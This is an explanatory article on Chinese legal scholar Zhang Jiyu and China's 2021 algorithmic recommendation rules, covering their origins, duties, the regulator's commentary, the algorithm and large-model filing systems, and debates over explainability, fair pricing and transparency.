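# Zhang Jiyu on algorithm governance and China's algorithm regulations

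## Who is Zhang Jiyu, and how does Zhang read China's 2021 algorithm rules?

Zhang Jiyu (张吉豫) is a Chinese legal scholar at the Law and Technology Institute and Law School of Renmin University of China, in Beijing. Zhang writes on the law of algorithms, often through copyright and online platforms. In *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law*, Zhang (2022) used the software that platforms run to catch infringing uploads as a test case for law enforced by machines. In *Duty of Care of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers for Copyright Protection*, Zhang and Wang (2025) asked how much care a platform owes to copyright holders when its own algorithm makes the recommendations. Readers may confuse Zhang Jiyu with Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang Linghan, but not Zhang Jiyu, was one of the seven drafters of a scholars'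 proposal for a national AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024).

Algorithm governance (算法治理) is the Chinese term for the rules and institutions that control how companies use algorithms on the public. Its central text is the Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services (the Provisions). Four government departments issued the Provisions on 31 December 2021, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads enforcement. The Washington think tank CSIS, in its *Original Source* profile, describes the CAC as a relatively new agency that serves as the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

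### Where the rules came from

The Provisions began as a response to algorithms that selected news. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" through the state press to a backlash against Toutiao, an app that used an algorithm to pick stories for its readers. The Communist Party was used to setting a single narrative and choosing which stories reached people, but Toutiao's algorithm now determined much of what they saw. Between 2017 and 2020, regulators took stopgap measures against particular applications, while policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government studied what a broader rule might look like.

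In 2020, a magazine article built on research by Chinese sociologists of labour described how food-delivery platforms' algorithms set riders' routes and delivery times in ways that exploited and endangered them. The article went viral and the public turned on the companies. Within a year, the draft rules included a provision on scheduling algorithms. Sheehan thinks the parts on user rights and business conduct were added during this later stage, when academics, journalists and companies were pressing for their own concerns to be included in a regulation first meant for online content. That would explain why the same document covers trending topics, price discrimination and riders' rest days.

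The CAC released a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), a translation from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. On 17 September, the CAC and eight other departments issued a broader policy document, which is described in an essay in CSIS's translation series. 安 (2023), in *算法透明层次论* (An Jincheng, on levels of algorithmic transparency), gives its number, 7 of 2021, and its title, which translates as Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Comprehensive Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms. Guiding opinions are policy, not law, and they direct officials and signal intentions to companies. These opinions set a goal of building a national system of algorithm governance in about three years. They placed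 the draft Provisions within a larger programme, but cannot have prompted them, because the draft had come out three weeks earlier. 许 and 程 (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应* (Xu Ke and Cheng Hua, on the "algorithm paradox"), report that 2021 is widely considered the first year of algorithm governance in China.

The CAC issued the August draft alone, but the national market regulator and the ministries responsible for telecommunications and policing also signed the final version in December. Graham Webster lists the main differences between the two versions in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The final version added articles on fake news, the elderly and monopolistic conduct, and Webster suspects the market regulator had a role in the last of these. It also dropped a ban on discriminatory or biased user tags and raised the maximum fine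 from 30,000 yuan to 100,000.

### What the Provisions require

The official Chinese text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), has 35 articles in six chapters. It is a departmental rule, which ranks below a statute, and under Article 2, statutes and administrative regulations prevail where they provide otherwise. The statutes it is based on include the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), China's 2021 data protection statute. Article 24 of the PIPL governs automated decision-making, which means using programs to analyse a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and make decisions on that basis.

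Article 2 covers five types of algorithm, when a service uses them to provide information to users. The text gives no examples, but ordinary ones are easy to supply:

- generative or synthetic algorithms, which produce text, images, sound or video;
- personalised push algorithms, which fill a news or video feed for one particular user;
- ranking and selection algorithms, which draw up charts and lists of trending topics;
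- search-filtering algorithms, which settle what a query returns;
- scheduling algorithms, which allot tasks, as when a delivery platform assigns an order to a rider.

The list ends with the character 等 ("and the like"), so it is open-ended. It also isn't limited to particular techniques, so a simple sorting formula could fall under the Provisions as readily as a neural network. Sheehan points out that the words "artificial intelligence" appear nowhere in the Provisions.

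Most of the duties on providers concern content. Under Article 6 they must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", stock official phrases for material the Party approves of, and must keep illegal information out of their recommendations. Article 9 requires them to have a database of features for recognising illegal and harmful information. They must stop transmitting any illegal material they find, remove it, keep records and report it to the CAC, and they must label any unlabelled synthetic content they find before passing it on. Article 10 bars them from building illegal or harmful keywords into a user's profile. Article 11 requires them to set up ways for staff to intervene manually and to show approved material on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. News services need a licence and may not generate fake news (Article 13). Article 14 forbids fake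 accounts, fake likes, and manipulating rankings to sway public opinion or evade supervision.

Other duties concern how a provider runs its algorithms. Article 7 makes the provider primarily responsible for their security and requires internal systems for reviewing how they work, reviewing ethics, protecting data, countering fraud and handling incidents. Article 8 requires regular audits of models, data and results, and prohibits models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Article 15 bars providers from using algorithms to obstruct competitors. Article 12 encourages but does not require providers to make their ranking and display rules clearer and more explainable. Explainability is the degree to which the people an algorithm affects can understand how it works or its results.

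Users' rights come mainly from Articles 16 and 17. A provider must tell users that it uses algorithmic recommendation and publish the basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms of the service. It must offer either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and it must let them choose or delete the tags attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests, the provider must give an explanation and is liable under the law. Article 22 requires providers to have a complaints channel with stated procedures and time limits.

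Four groups have an article each:

- Minors (Article 18): providers must offer suitable modes and services, and may not push harmful content at them or draw them into internet addiction.
- The elderly (Article 19): services must take account of their needs in travel, medical care, shopping and official business, and providers must watch for fraud.
- Workers (Article 20): platforms that schedule work must protect pay, rest and leave, and must improve the algorithms that govern orders, pay, hours, rewards and penalties.
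- Consumers (Article 21): sellers may not use a person's preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms.

Much of the supervision depends on whether a service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning it can shape public opinion or move people to act. Services that meet this test must register information about their algorithms with the CAC (Article 24), a duty known as algorithm filing (算法备案), and carry out a security assessment (Article 27). All providers must keep network logs and give inspectors technical and data support (Article 28).

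The penalties are modest and uneven. Article 31 covers breaches of the duties on internal systems, audits, labelling, profiling, manipulation, notice, user choice, complaints and filing. Where no higher law sets a penalty, the authorities may warn the provider, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem. They suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to roughly 15,000 US dollars) only if it refuses or the case is serious. Article 32 covers breaches of the articles on minors, the elderly, workers and consumers, along with most of the content duties and the rule on competition. It sets no penalty itself and refers officials to other laws and rules. The regulation therefore attaches no fine of its own to the article protecting workers, even though the case of riders did much to widen the regulation. Under Article 33, a provider that obtains its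 filing by concealment or false papers loses the filing and, in serious cases, faces the same fine as under Article 31.

### The regulator's own commentary

On 3 March 2022, two days after the rules took effect, the CAC published a short commentary on the legal thinking behind them. CSIS translated it as Cyberspace Administration of China's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, though the Chinese title (规范算法推荐 发展科技法理) is nearer to "Regulating algorithmic recommendation, developing the jurisprudence of science and technology". The translation credits the CAC and names no individual author. One of the commentary's four principles is "co-construction, co-governance and sharing" (共建共治共享), a formula Zhang also applies to copyright. But the formula is a stock phrase of Chinese social policy, so its appearance in both places is poor evidence that Zhang wrote the commentary. Zhang's copyright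 article supports attributing only one of the four principles, co-governance, to Zhang.

#### Ethics joined to law

The commentary's unnamed writer sees ethics entering the Provisions at two levels. Article 4 takes general principles found in AI ethics codes (fairness, openness, good faith) and makes them binding on every provider. Article 8 addresses a specific ethical concern by prohibiting models that cultivate addiction or overspending. The writer argues that law must rely on ethics for now because technology is moving quickly and the law for an "intelligent society" is still unsettled. As further evidence, the writer cites the requirement for "science and technology ethics review" added to Article 7 after the August draft.

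A comparison of the two texts supports the point about Article 7 but not the quotation from Article 8. The CAC commentary says Article 8 forbids models that offend "public order and good manners", but that wording comes from the draft. The text the CAC issued forbids models that break laws and regulations or violate ethics and morals. The final wording would have supported the writer's argument better, because it mentions ethics explicitly. The commentary also doesn't address a harder problem, which is that Article 7 requires companies to set up an ethics review without specifying who conducts it, by what standard, or what happens when a product fails. A company could meet that requirement by doing very little.

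#### Co-governance

Co-governance means that the state, companies, industry bodies and citizens share the work of governing algorithms. The commentary lists five headings here without citing article numbers: government supervision, self-governance by companies, self-discipline by industry, industry standards, and easier ways for citizens to defend their rights. All five have a basis in the rules. Articles 3 and 28 give departments their supervisory powers, Article 7 covers companies' internal systems, Article 5 covers industry bodies and their standards, and Articles 22 and 30 let users and the public complain.

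This description is accurate, but it is less clear about how much power each party has. Article 5 merely "encourages" industry bodies to act. Citizens may complain to a provider or report it to the authorities, but they have no role in setting standards or in assessments. Government departments can inspect, order changes and impose penalties. Everyone has a task under the Provisions, but the state makes the decisions. The commentary's talk of "diverse entities" taking part jointly makes this arrangement sound more equal than it is.

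#### Graded and classified governance

Graded and classified governance (分级分类治理) means setting different duties for algorithms according to their type and risk. Zhang describes it as a common principle of Chinese internet law, found in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the PIPL, and as a safeguard against "one-size-fits-all" legislation. In the CAC commentary, Zhang identifies it in three parts of the 2021 rules: a general instruction to build a graded system, the extra duties of filing and self-assessment for services that can affect public opinion, and the separate articles for minors, the elderly, workers and consumers. Zhang justifies the extra duties by the national security risk these services pose.

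It also cites Article 19 twice, once for the graded system and once for the elderly. The second citation is correct, but the graded system is in Article 23 of the final text. It was in Article 19 of the DigiChina draft, which had no article on the elderly. The commentary describes the system in its final form, with the telecommunications, police and market authorities joining the CAC, so the writer seems to have updated the description but not the article number. The numbers for the four protected groups, Articles 18 to 21, are all correct.

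More important than the number is what Article 23 contains. It instructs the departments to establish a graded system and gives them five criteria:

- whether the service can affect public opinion or mobilise people;
- the category of its content;
- the number of its users;
- the importance of the data it handles;
- how far it interferes with users' behaviour.

The article that the commentary calls the "concentrated embodiment" of graded governance is a plan, since it does not define any grades or attach duties to them. Within the Provisions, only the criterion of public opinion and mobilisation brings heavier obligations. A shopping service with hundreds of millions of customers and deep influence over what they buy would score high on at least two of the other criteria, but it would have no extra duties unless it also met the public-opinion test.

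#### Security and development

The last principle is that regulation should give equal weight to security and development, so that control does not stifle a growing industry. The commentary gives two examples, again without article numbers. The first is the function for choosing or deleting user tags, in Article 17, which the writer believes reflects a balance among several parties' interests. The writer does not explain how, but the drafting history suggests an explanation. The August draft let users "choose, revise, or delete" any tag used for recommendation. The December version removed the power to revise and covered only tags aimed at a user's personal characteristics. If this is the balance the writer had in mind, it was reached by reducing users' powers to suit what platforms could manage. The second example is filing, which the commentary treats as a flexible instrument that collects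 information, publishes some of it and encourages companies to govern themselves. The writer acknowledges that filing still needs more detailed rules, which is the only unfinished work the commentary admits.

#### Description and praise

The CAC commentary claims that the Provisions are the world's first specific legal rules for recommendation algorithms in internet services. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese commentary from the same month, also calls them a world first, while examining the difficulties of putting them into practice. Sheehan, writing from outside China two years later, credits the country with the first detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common uses of AI.

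Other passages in the commentary only praise the Provisions. The writer calls their way of combining ethics and law "more organic and scientific", credits them with a "systematic governance path" and ties them to China's "world-leading advantages" in a new industrial revolution. The writer offers no evidence that the rules were effective, and nobody could have had any when the rules were two days old.

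The commentary's choice of topics is also revealing. It discusses ethics review, user tags and the protection of the elderly, but not the duty to promote mainstream values, the hand-curated trending lists, the database of harmful information or the licensing of news, although the regulation began with content control and most of its second chapter is about it. It also omits the penalties, and doesn't mention that the sanctions for violating the protections of the four groups it cites as examples of targeted protection are in other laws.

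## What is algorithm filing for, and how well does it work?

Algorithm filing is officials' main source of information about the algorithms that the Provisions govern. The Cyberspace Administration of China commentary of March 2022 presented it as flexible governance (柔性治理) that would inform the regulator and the public and encourage companies to govern themselves. Zhang Jiyu published 论算法备案制度 ("On the Algorithm Filing System") in the law journal 东方法学 in 2023. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) cites Zhang's article for the background point that Chinese officials used filing in other fields long before they applied it to algorithms.

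### The procedure

Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability must file, but the Provisions define neither term. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (on the difficulties of the filing duty), explains that companies have to rely on the definition in a separate CAC rule on security assessments. That rule covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

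In practice, filing covers even more services. The Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to serve users in China to file, even though a comment in the same document quotes Article 24, which limits the duty to services that meet the test. Pi and colleagues find that filing now applies to all public-facing AI services in China, wherever their developers are based. The commentary justified the extra duty by the national security risk of certain services, but a test this broad does little to identify them.

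The DigiChina text of Articles 24 to 26 sets out the steps:

1. The company has ten working days from the start of its service to file through the CAC's online system.
2. The national or provincial CAC office checks whether the papers are complete. If they are, it must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If they aren't, it must refuse and give its reasons within the same period.
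3. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. It reports any change to the filed information within ten working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

According to the Guangzhou guide, the main filing documents are a letter of commitment, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The company must also name an employee responsible for the algorithm and describe the product, including its monthly active users, its controls over personalisation and its protections for young people.

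The self-assessment follows a CAC template, and Pi and colleagues found seven versions for different kinds of algorithm. All seven cover risk and users' rights. The template for personalised feeds adds safeguards for content diversity, the one for scheduling adds an evaluation of the algorithm's decisions, and the two for generative AI add the security of the model and its data. These templates are the closest the filing system comes to the graded and classified governance called for in Article 23, although they sort algorithms by type and not by grade of risk.

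A company that fails to file faces only the mild penalties of Article 31. Losing its place in an app store would hurt it far more, and Pi and colleagues report that some stores now demand a filing number before they list a new app. In a better-known case, Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (on filing for generative AI) that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023. The law firm Guantao, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* (on how companies should understand filing), names the store as Apple's and relays a suggestion that the apps' developers had not filed. But the notice to developers that Xie and Zhao quote mentions a licence from the industry ministry, whereas filings go to the CAC, so the removals are weak evidence of how filing is enforced.

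### The extension to generative AI

The government first widened the filing duty in January 2023, when rules took effect on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Under these rules, companies must file if they serve users directly or supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu therefore has two filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and one for its business customers.

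Seven departments then issued the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 17 repeats the public-opinion test. Services that meet it must carry out a security assessment. They must also file, and update or cancel their filings, under the 2021 Provisions, so on paper chatbots follow the procedure that regulators designed for news feeds.

In practice, the authorities soon departed from the text. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described a second procedure, large-model filing, which the authorities require in addition for generative AI products open to the public. The company submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It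 also gives the provincial regulator accounts for testing the model before release, and may have to retrain the model several times until the CAC is satisfied. A third procedure, registration (登记), covers services that connect to a model already on file, according to the Guangzhou guide.

Filing and assessment before release were still central to the regime in late 2026. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says they brought data and models under supervision, but finds that Chinese rules do not cover AI agents at all.

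### The three functions against the record

Filing has the strongest record on collecting information. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the user manual that companies download from the filing website. Its screenshots show forms whose completed versions are never made public. Companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used to train the model, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They must upload the self-assessment as a PDF. The manual also has headings for the algorithm's strategy and risks, but no screenshots of the questions. Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gives the government the code itself, although this is a common belief abroad.

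It is less clear what the CAC can do with the material. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. That is one anecdote from the system's early days, but over three years later Pi and colleagues still could not establish how officials verify technical submissions or whether they have the capacity to.

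The filings are more informative in bulk. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025. Liu counted 940 by April 2024, but included only deep synthesis services. Generative AI accounts for 87% of the 2025 total, so only about one entry in eight concerns the feeds, rankings and scheduling systems for which regulators created the registry. About three-quarters of the organisations have a single entry, while Tencent has the most, with 33, and ByteDance has 23. DeepSeek has only two, the first published in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it widely known. Data like these can show the CAC who is active in the industry and how fast it is changing, even if nobody checks the technical details.

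The public learns much less. When the CAC released the first 30 filings in August 2022, most were a single page with six short answers. According to Weibo's entry for its "hot search" list of trending topics, the algorithm adds a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark that an outsider could practically have guessed this. Users can't work out from the formula why one topic outranks another, and the formula has no term for the manual intervention in trending lists that Article 11 requires platforms to provide for.

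Public access to the filings is also poor. Liu says the filing website has a lookup function, but Pi and colleagues found no way to search or filter the full set of entries. The CAC posts them in batches as Word documents, which researchers have to compile themselves. By contrast, the British government's register of its own algorithms is detailed and searchable, but no outside body verifies its records. People can learn from China's filings that an algorithm exists and who runs it, but little about how it works. Other articles govern the explanations that companies owe to individual users.

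The third function, self-governance, has the least evidence behind it. A company that has to appoint a responsible employee, write security procedures and assess its own algorithm could plausibly notice problems it would otherwise have missed. But the company writes the assessment itself and the public cannot read it, so outsiders cannot tell a serious review from a routine one. Some local governments also pay companies for obtaining a filing number, whatever the quality of their self-assessments. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the Provisions.

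### Notice or licence?

Lawyers disagree about whether a filing number only shows that a company has notified the regulator or is a licence the company needs to operate. Articles 24 and 25 support the first reading, since the filing deadline falls after the service has begun and officials must accept any complete set of papers.

Bit Wise cites two scholars who disagree about filing for generative AI. Angela Huyue Zhang (no connection with Zhang Jiyu's work) wrote that many AI companies now merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Sheehan says that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise suggest that the answer depends on the procedure. They regard ordinary algorithm filing as largely a formality, but say that large-model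 filing lets officials keep a product offline. A company cannot formally fail large-model filing, but it can spend a long time adjusting and resubmitting its model.

The CAC had accepted 190 large models by August 2024, but it doesn't publish unsuccessful applications, so outsiders can't calculate a rejection rate. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the process. That isn't an acceptance rate, because research institutions had built 60 of the models and may never have meant to release them.

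Pi and colleagues describe the whole Chinese system as "pre-market approval", which is broader than their own comparison of the two procedures supports. In that comparison, algorithm filing involves an online procedural check, while large models go through consultation, testing and substantive review. They also note that the offline part of the large-model procedure has no explicit legal basis. However, if an app store requires a filing number before listing an app, even algorithm filing becomes a condition of launch.

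Chinese administrative lawyers draw finer distinctions, and Liu identifies four theories of what filing is. The first is that filing is in substance a licence, because a company cannot enter the market without it. The second is that it is an official confirmation, by which the state vouches to others that the company has met the requirements. The third is that it is a notice, which neither shifts the algorithm's risks to the regulator nor excuses the company from later liability. The fourth is that it is a "factual act", in which officials gather and archive information, and which by itself changes nobody's rights or duties.

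Liu chooses the fourth theory, but then recommends strict review and firm approval before a service goes ahead. This undermines the classification, because a procedure that can stop a company from operating affects its rights. *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* (Wang Youhai, 2023), which covers administrative filing in general, rejects the factual-act theory. Wang regards filing as an administrative act without a settled legal form that obliges people to supply information but does not forbid the activity in the meantime. On that view, large-model filing is an example of licensing under the name of filing, a problem Wang identifies across Chinese administration.

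Liu cites Zhang Jiyu's 2023 article to support the claim that algorithm filing is a type of administrative filing. All four theories start from that claim, so it does not commit Zhang to any of them. The commentary's phrase "flexible governance" fits the view of filing as a notice better than the view of it as a licence, but the commentary predates large-model filing.

### What critics want changed

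Liu first complains that neither companies nor officials can tell exactly which services must file or how closely anyone will examine them. Liu would decide both by weighing an algorithm's risk, its effect on the public interest, how explainable it is and how well the company already complies. This would give officials better reasons for their choices than the present test does. Liu would also let companies use algorithms they had developed themselves without filing or disclosure, provided the algorithms were explainable. This would do harm, because large platforms build many of their own systems and the exemption could remove some of the most influential algorithms from the registry.

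Liu objects that companies largely choose what to disclose, and proposes a list of protected matters, such as trade secrets and personal privacy, with graded disclosure of everything else and a channel for public feedback and reports. In *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization*, Wan and Peng (2024) propose using technical standards to define what transparency requires. Regulators have since moved in this direction for generative AI. A national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect in 2025, and Pi and colleagues say it is now the practical benchmark for large-model filing. The standard does not help users who want to understand a trending list.

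*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025, on the present state and future of filing for generative AI) focuses mainly on weak follow-up. It finds that the authorities don't fully perform their own filing duties. It recommends separate review standards for different classes of algorithm, clear instructions to applicants on correcting their application documents, and random inspections after filing. It also recommends that departments share information and adjust their scrutiny to a company's compliance record.

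The commentary had already acknowledged that filing needed more detailed rules, but it offered no review standard or inspection scheme to address these complaints. More inspections would also require more staff. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the volume of large-model filings and was considering reviewing only high-risk models thoroughly. In August 2024, the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies.

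## Do the rules make automated decisions explainable and fair?

The public learns little from algorithm filing about how an algorithm works. A user who wants to know why an algorithm produced a particular feed, price or delivery deadline must rely on other duties, which people often treat as a single duty of "transparency". These duties come from the Provisions and Article 24 of the PIPL, and they differ in what they require and how firmly they require it.

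| Duty | Provisions | PIPL | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users that an algorithm is in use | Article 16 | Article 24, paragraph 1 (transparency in general) | Binding |
| Publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | Article 16 | None specific | Binding |
| Make ranking and display rules clear and explainable | Article 12 | None specific | Encouragement only |
| Offer an option without personal targeting, or a way to refuse | Article 17 | Article 24, paragraph 2 | Binding |
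| Let users choose or delete their tags | Article 17 | None specific | Binding |
| Explain a decision that seriously affects a person | Article 17 | Article 24, paragraph 3 | Binding |
| Let a person refuse a serious decision made by automation alone | None | Article 24, paragraph 3 | Binding |
| Avoid unreasonable differences in price or terms | Article 21 | Article 24, paragraph 1 | Binding |
| Protect minors, older people and workers | Articles 18, 19 and 20 | None specific | Binding |

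The notice duty is the easiest to meet. A video app can satisfy Article 16 with a general statement that it ranks clips by viewing history, without telling users why they were shown a particular clip. Article 12 goes further by encouraging transparency, but neither penalty article mentions it. An points out that the August 2021 draft made transparency compulsory, and takes the change as a sign that the drafters had doubts. But the PIPL, which outranks the Provisions, still requires transparency whenever a company uses personal information to make automated decisions.

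Companies may offer an untargeted version instead of an off switch, so an algorithm may still rank what users see after they opt out. An IT professional whose commentary on the new switches appears in CSIS's translation series tested them in March 2022 on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping app Taobao. The switches existed, but the writer needed a fair amount of time to find them in several major apps. The writer suggested that regulators require companies to get users' express permission before personalising anything.

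The PIPL is stronger than the Provisions on explanation. The Provisions oblige the provider to explain, while the PIPL gives the individual a right to ask for an explanation and a right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means. These protections apply only when the effect on the person is serious, and neither text defines how serious. A refused loan would probably qualify. Wang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, describes how lenders can score applicants on their online purchases and social networks, which few applicants would expect lenders to consider.

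The PIPL also requires companies to assess the impact of automated decisions in advance (Article 55) and to audit their handling of personal information regularly (Article 54). China Justice Observer's *How Does China Address Platform Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-Making?* (2021) noted that the law does not settle whether companies must publish these assessments or how they are liable for the damage their algorithms cause.

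### What fairness requires

The PIPL requires the results of automated decisions to be fair and impartial, and both it and the Provisions ban "unreasonable" differences in price and other terms. Neither defines what makes a difference unreasonable. An essay in CSIS's series notes that the E-Commerce Law and the consumer protection law had already responded to such pricing, which the Chinese press calls 大数据杀熟 ("using big data to fleece regular customers").

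Some of the protections for particular groups are more specific than others. Article 18, on minors, contains definite bans, while Article 19, on older people, is mostly general. Article 20, on workers, sets no maximum hours or minimum pay per order, so an inspector has to find the standard in labour law. It doesn't give riders a right to an explanation either. The PIPL may help them, because the third paragraph of its Article 24 protects any "individual", not only customers. A rider whose income fell after the platform changed how it assigned orders could arguably use it.

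Wang identifies a kind of unfairness that a ban on differential treatment may miss. An algorithm can put people at a disadvantage because its training data contains too few people like them. The fintech company Ant Group built its systems on data about heavy internet users, and Wang warns that these systems may undervalue customers who are seldom online, a group that would include many older people. Wang recommends specific requirements for the data used in automated decisions, backed by algorithm audits.

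### An invented example: one hotel room, two prices

Suppose Mei and Jun search the same travel app at the same moment for the same room, night and cancellation terms. Mei sees a price of 500 yuan and Jun sees 560, or 12% more.

Whether this is lawful depends on why the prices differ. If the app worked out from Jun's past bookings that he would pay more, the case clearly falls under Article 21 of the Provisions and the first paragraph of Article 24. If Mei received a discount for new customers, the app still used both users' buying histories, but the difference is easier to defend as reasonable. Xu and Cheng doubt that regulators can draw an agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable differential pricing. They would instead judge the process by whether the app states the reason for the lower price when showing it ("first order discount", for example) and lets users opt out.

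Whatever the reason, the app must tell Jun that it uses an algorithm and describe the algorithm's basic principles. It must also let him delete a tag such as "frequent business traveller" and handle his complaint within its stated time limit. He can refuse personal targeting too, but this might not change the price. Xu and Cheng treat the PIPL's opt-out as a remedy for unfair pricing, although the paragraph containing it refers to pushed information and marketing and does not mention prices.

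His right to an explanation is less certain. A single loss of 60 yuan is hard to call a serious effect, but the same surcharge on 100 bookings a year would cost him 6,000 yuan. If the right applies and the app refuses his request, Article 50 of the PIPL requires the app to give reasons and lets him sue.

To win, Jun would have to connect the price to his personal data. Two screenshots prove that the prices differed, but not why. The company might answer that Mei had a coupon or that the hotel changed its rate between the two searches. If a breach of his rights in personal information caused harm, Article 69 of the PIPL makes the company liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. But Jun still has to prove the breach, and the company holds most of the evidence.

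It is also unsettled what the company may keep secret. An proposes that it may refuse to describe the whole model if it gives reasons, but must answer a user's questions about his own result, including why he got it, what would have changed it and whether his case is unusual. The company could answer with a counterfactual explanation, which shows how the result changes when one input is changed at a time. In Jun's case, the app might rerun his search with a different phone model and still get 560 yuan, then mark his account as new and get 500. Jun would learn that being an existing customer cost him 60 yuan, and the company would not have to reveal its code or the weight it gives to each factor.

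That division is An's proposal, not law. Officials can already see more than Jun can because companies must support their inspections. Article 29 of the Provisions requires the inspectors to protect trade secrets. A complaint to a regulator is therefore more promising than a lawsuit for a dispute over 60 yuan.

Newer rules may make such complaints easier. In December 2025 the state planning agency, the market regulator and the CAC issued the Internet Platform Pricing Conduct Rules. According to Huanqiu's news report *三部门联合出台新规* (2025), the rules push platforms to publish how they apply dynamic and differential pricing. Jun could then compare his 560 yuan with the published pricing rule.

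### Is transparency worth having?

Chinese scholars disagreed about the value of algorithmic transparency before the Provisions existed. Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* (on the myth of algorithmic transparency), argued that transparency is usually neither feasible nor necessary. Shen defined it narrowly, as disclosing an algorithm's elements in advance, including source code, input data and results.

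Shen argues that disclosure is often not feasible because it conflicts with more important interests. If an airport published how it selects passengers for extra screening, terrorists could use the information to avoid being selected. Google once published the criteria behind PageRank, but made them secret again after content farms and phishing sites used them to raise their search rankings. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and personal data.

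The argument against the need for disclosure is that people can see an algorithm without understanding it. Judges and ordinary users cannot read code. Even engineers cannot fully predict how the many parts of a large system will interact, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines what the company disclosed. Companies can also bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. Even experts with full access miss flaws. The Heartbleed security flaw was in open-source code for two years before anyone found it. Publishing a breathalyser's code also does not prevent wrong readings if its sensor has worn out.

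Shen therefore prefers accountability after the fact, and takes the American courts' treatment of file-sharing software as the model. The courts at first examined whether a service ran through a central server. Later they asked whether the company had contributed to copyright infringement, which they could decide without settling the question about servers. Shen concedes that transparency can play a supporting role in some cases.

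This argument is only a limited objection to the Chinese rules. Neither the Provisions nor Article 24 requires companies to publish source code. Shen also counts explanation and audit among the after-the-fact tools, so the right to have a serious decision explained is the kind of measure Shen favours. The argument is a stronger objection to Article 16, since a general description of a feed will rarely reveal discrimination. But accountability after the fact also has a weakness, because, as Jun's case illustrates, a person who cannot find out why a price was higher has little basis for starting a claim.

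An answers Shen directly, arguing that transparency has value in itself because people need some understanding of the systems used to judge them in order to make their own choices and keep their dignity. A borrower who never learns how a bank's algorithm assesses them cannot adjust to it. An accepts that other tools could replace transparency if it were only a way to assign blame or improve software. Transparency also restrains those who control algorithms, because they know that others are watching.

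An's main example of this restraint is the food-delivery company Meituan. An says that a legal claim over its delivery times would have been hard to establish, but that the company still disclosed and improved its algorithm to protect its public image. Journalists put Meituan under pressure before any rule required disclosure, so the example supports a narrower point than the one An draws from it. It is evidence that publicity can influence companies, and only indirectly evidence for a legal duty to disclose.

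On feasibility, An replies that many common models are simple enough to understand directly. Linear regression, which adds up factors multiplied by fixed weights, is in the Chinese secondary-school syllabus. Researchers can explain the results of more complex models afterwards, sometimes by replacing part of the model with a simpler one that behaves in nearly the same way. This only partly answers Shen's objection, because an approximation that is easy to follow can still misstate the reason for a decision.

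An then sorts the duties by how strictly the law should enforce them:

- Soft rules would cover choosing transparent designs and publishing source code. Companies could decline if they explained why.
- Intermediate rules would cover individual explanations, filing, impact assessments and audits. Procedures and deadlines would be strict, but the content would depend on the technology.
- Hard rules would cover telling people that an algorithm is making the decision, which needs no difficult technology. An wants courts to be able to annul official decisions made without such notice, and wants companies that fail to warn users of a known danger to face punitive damages.

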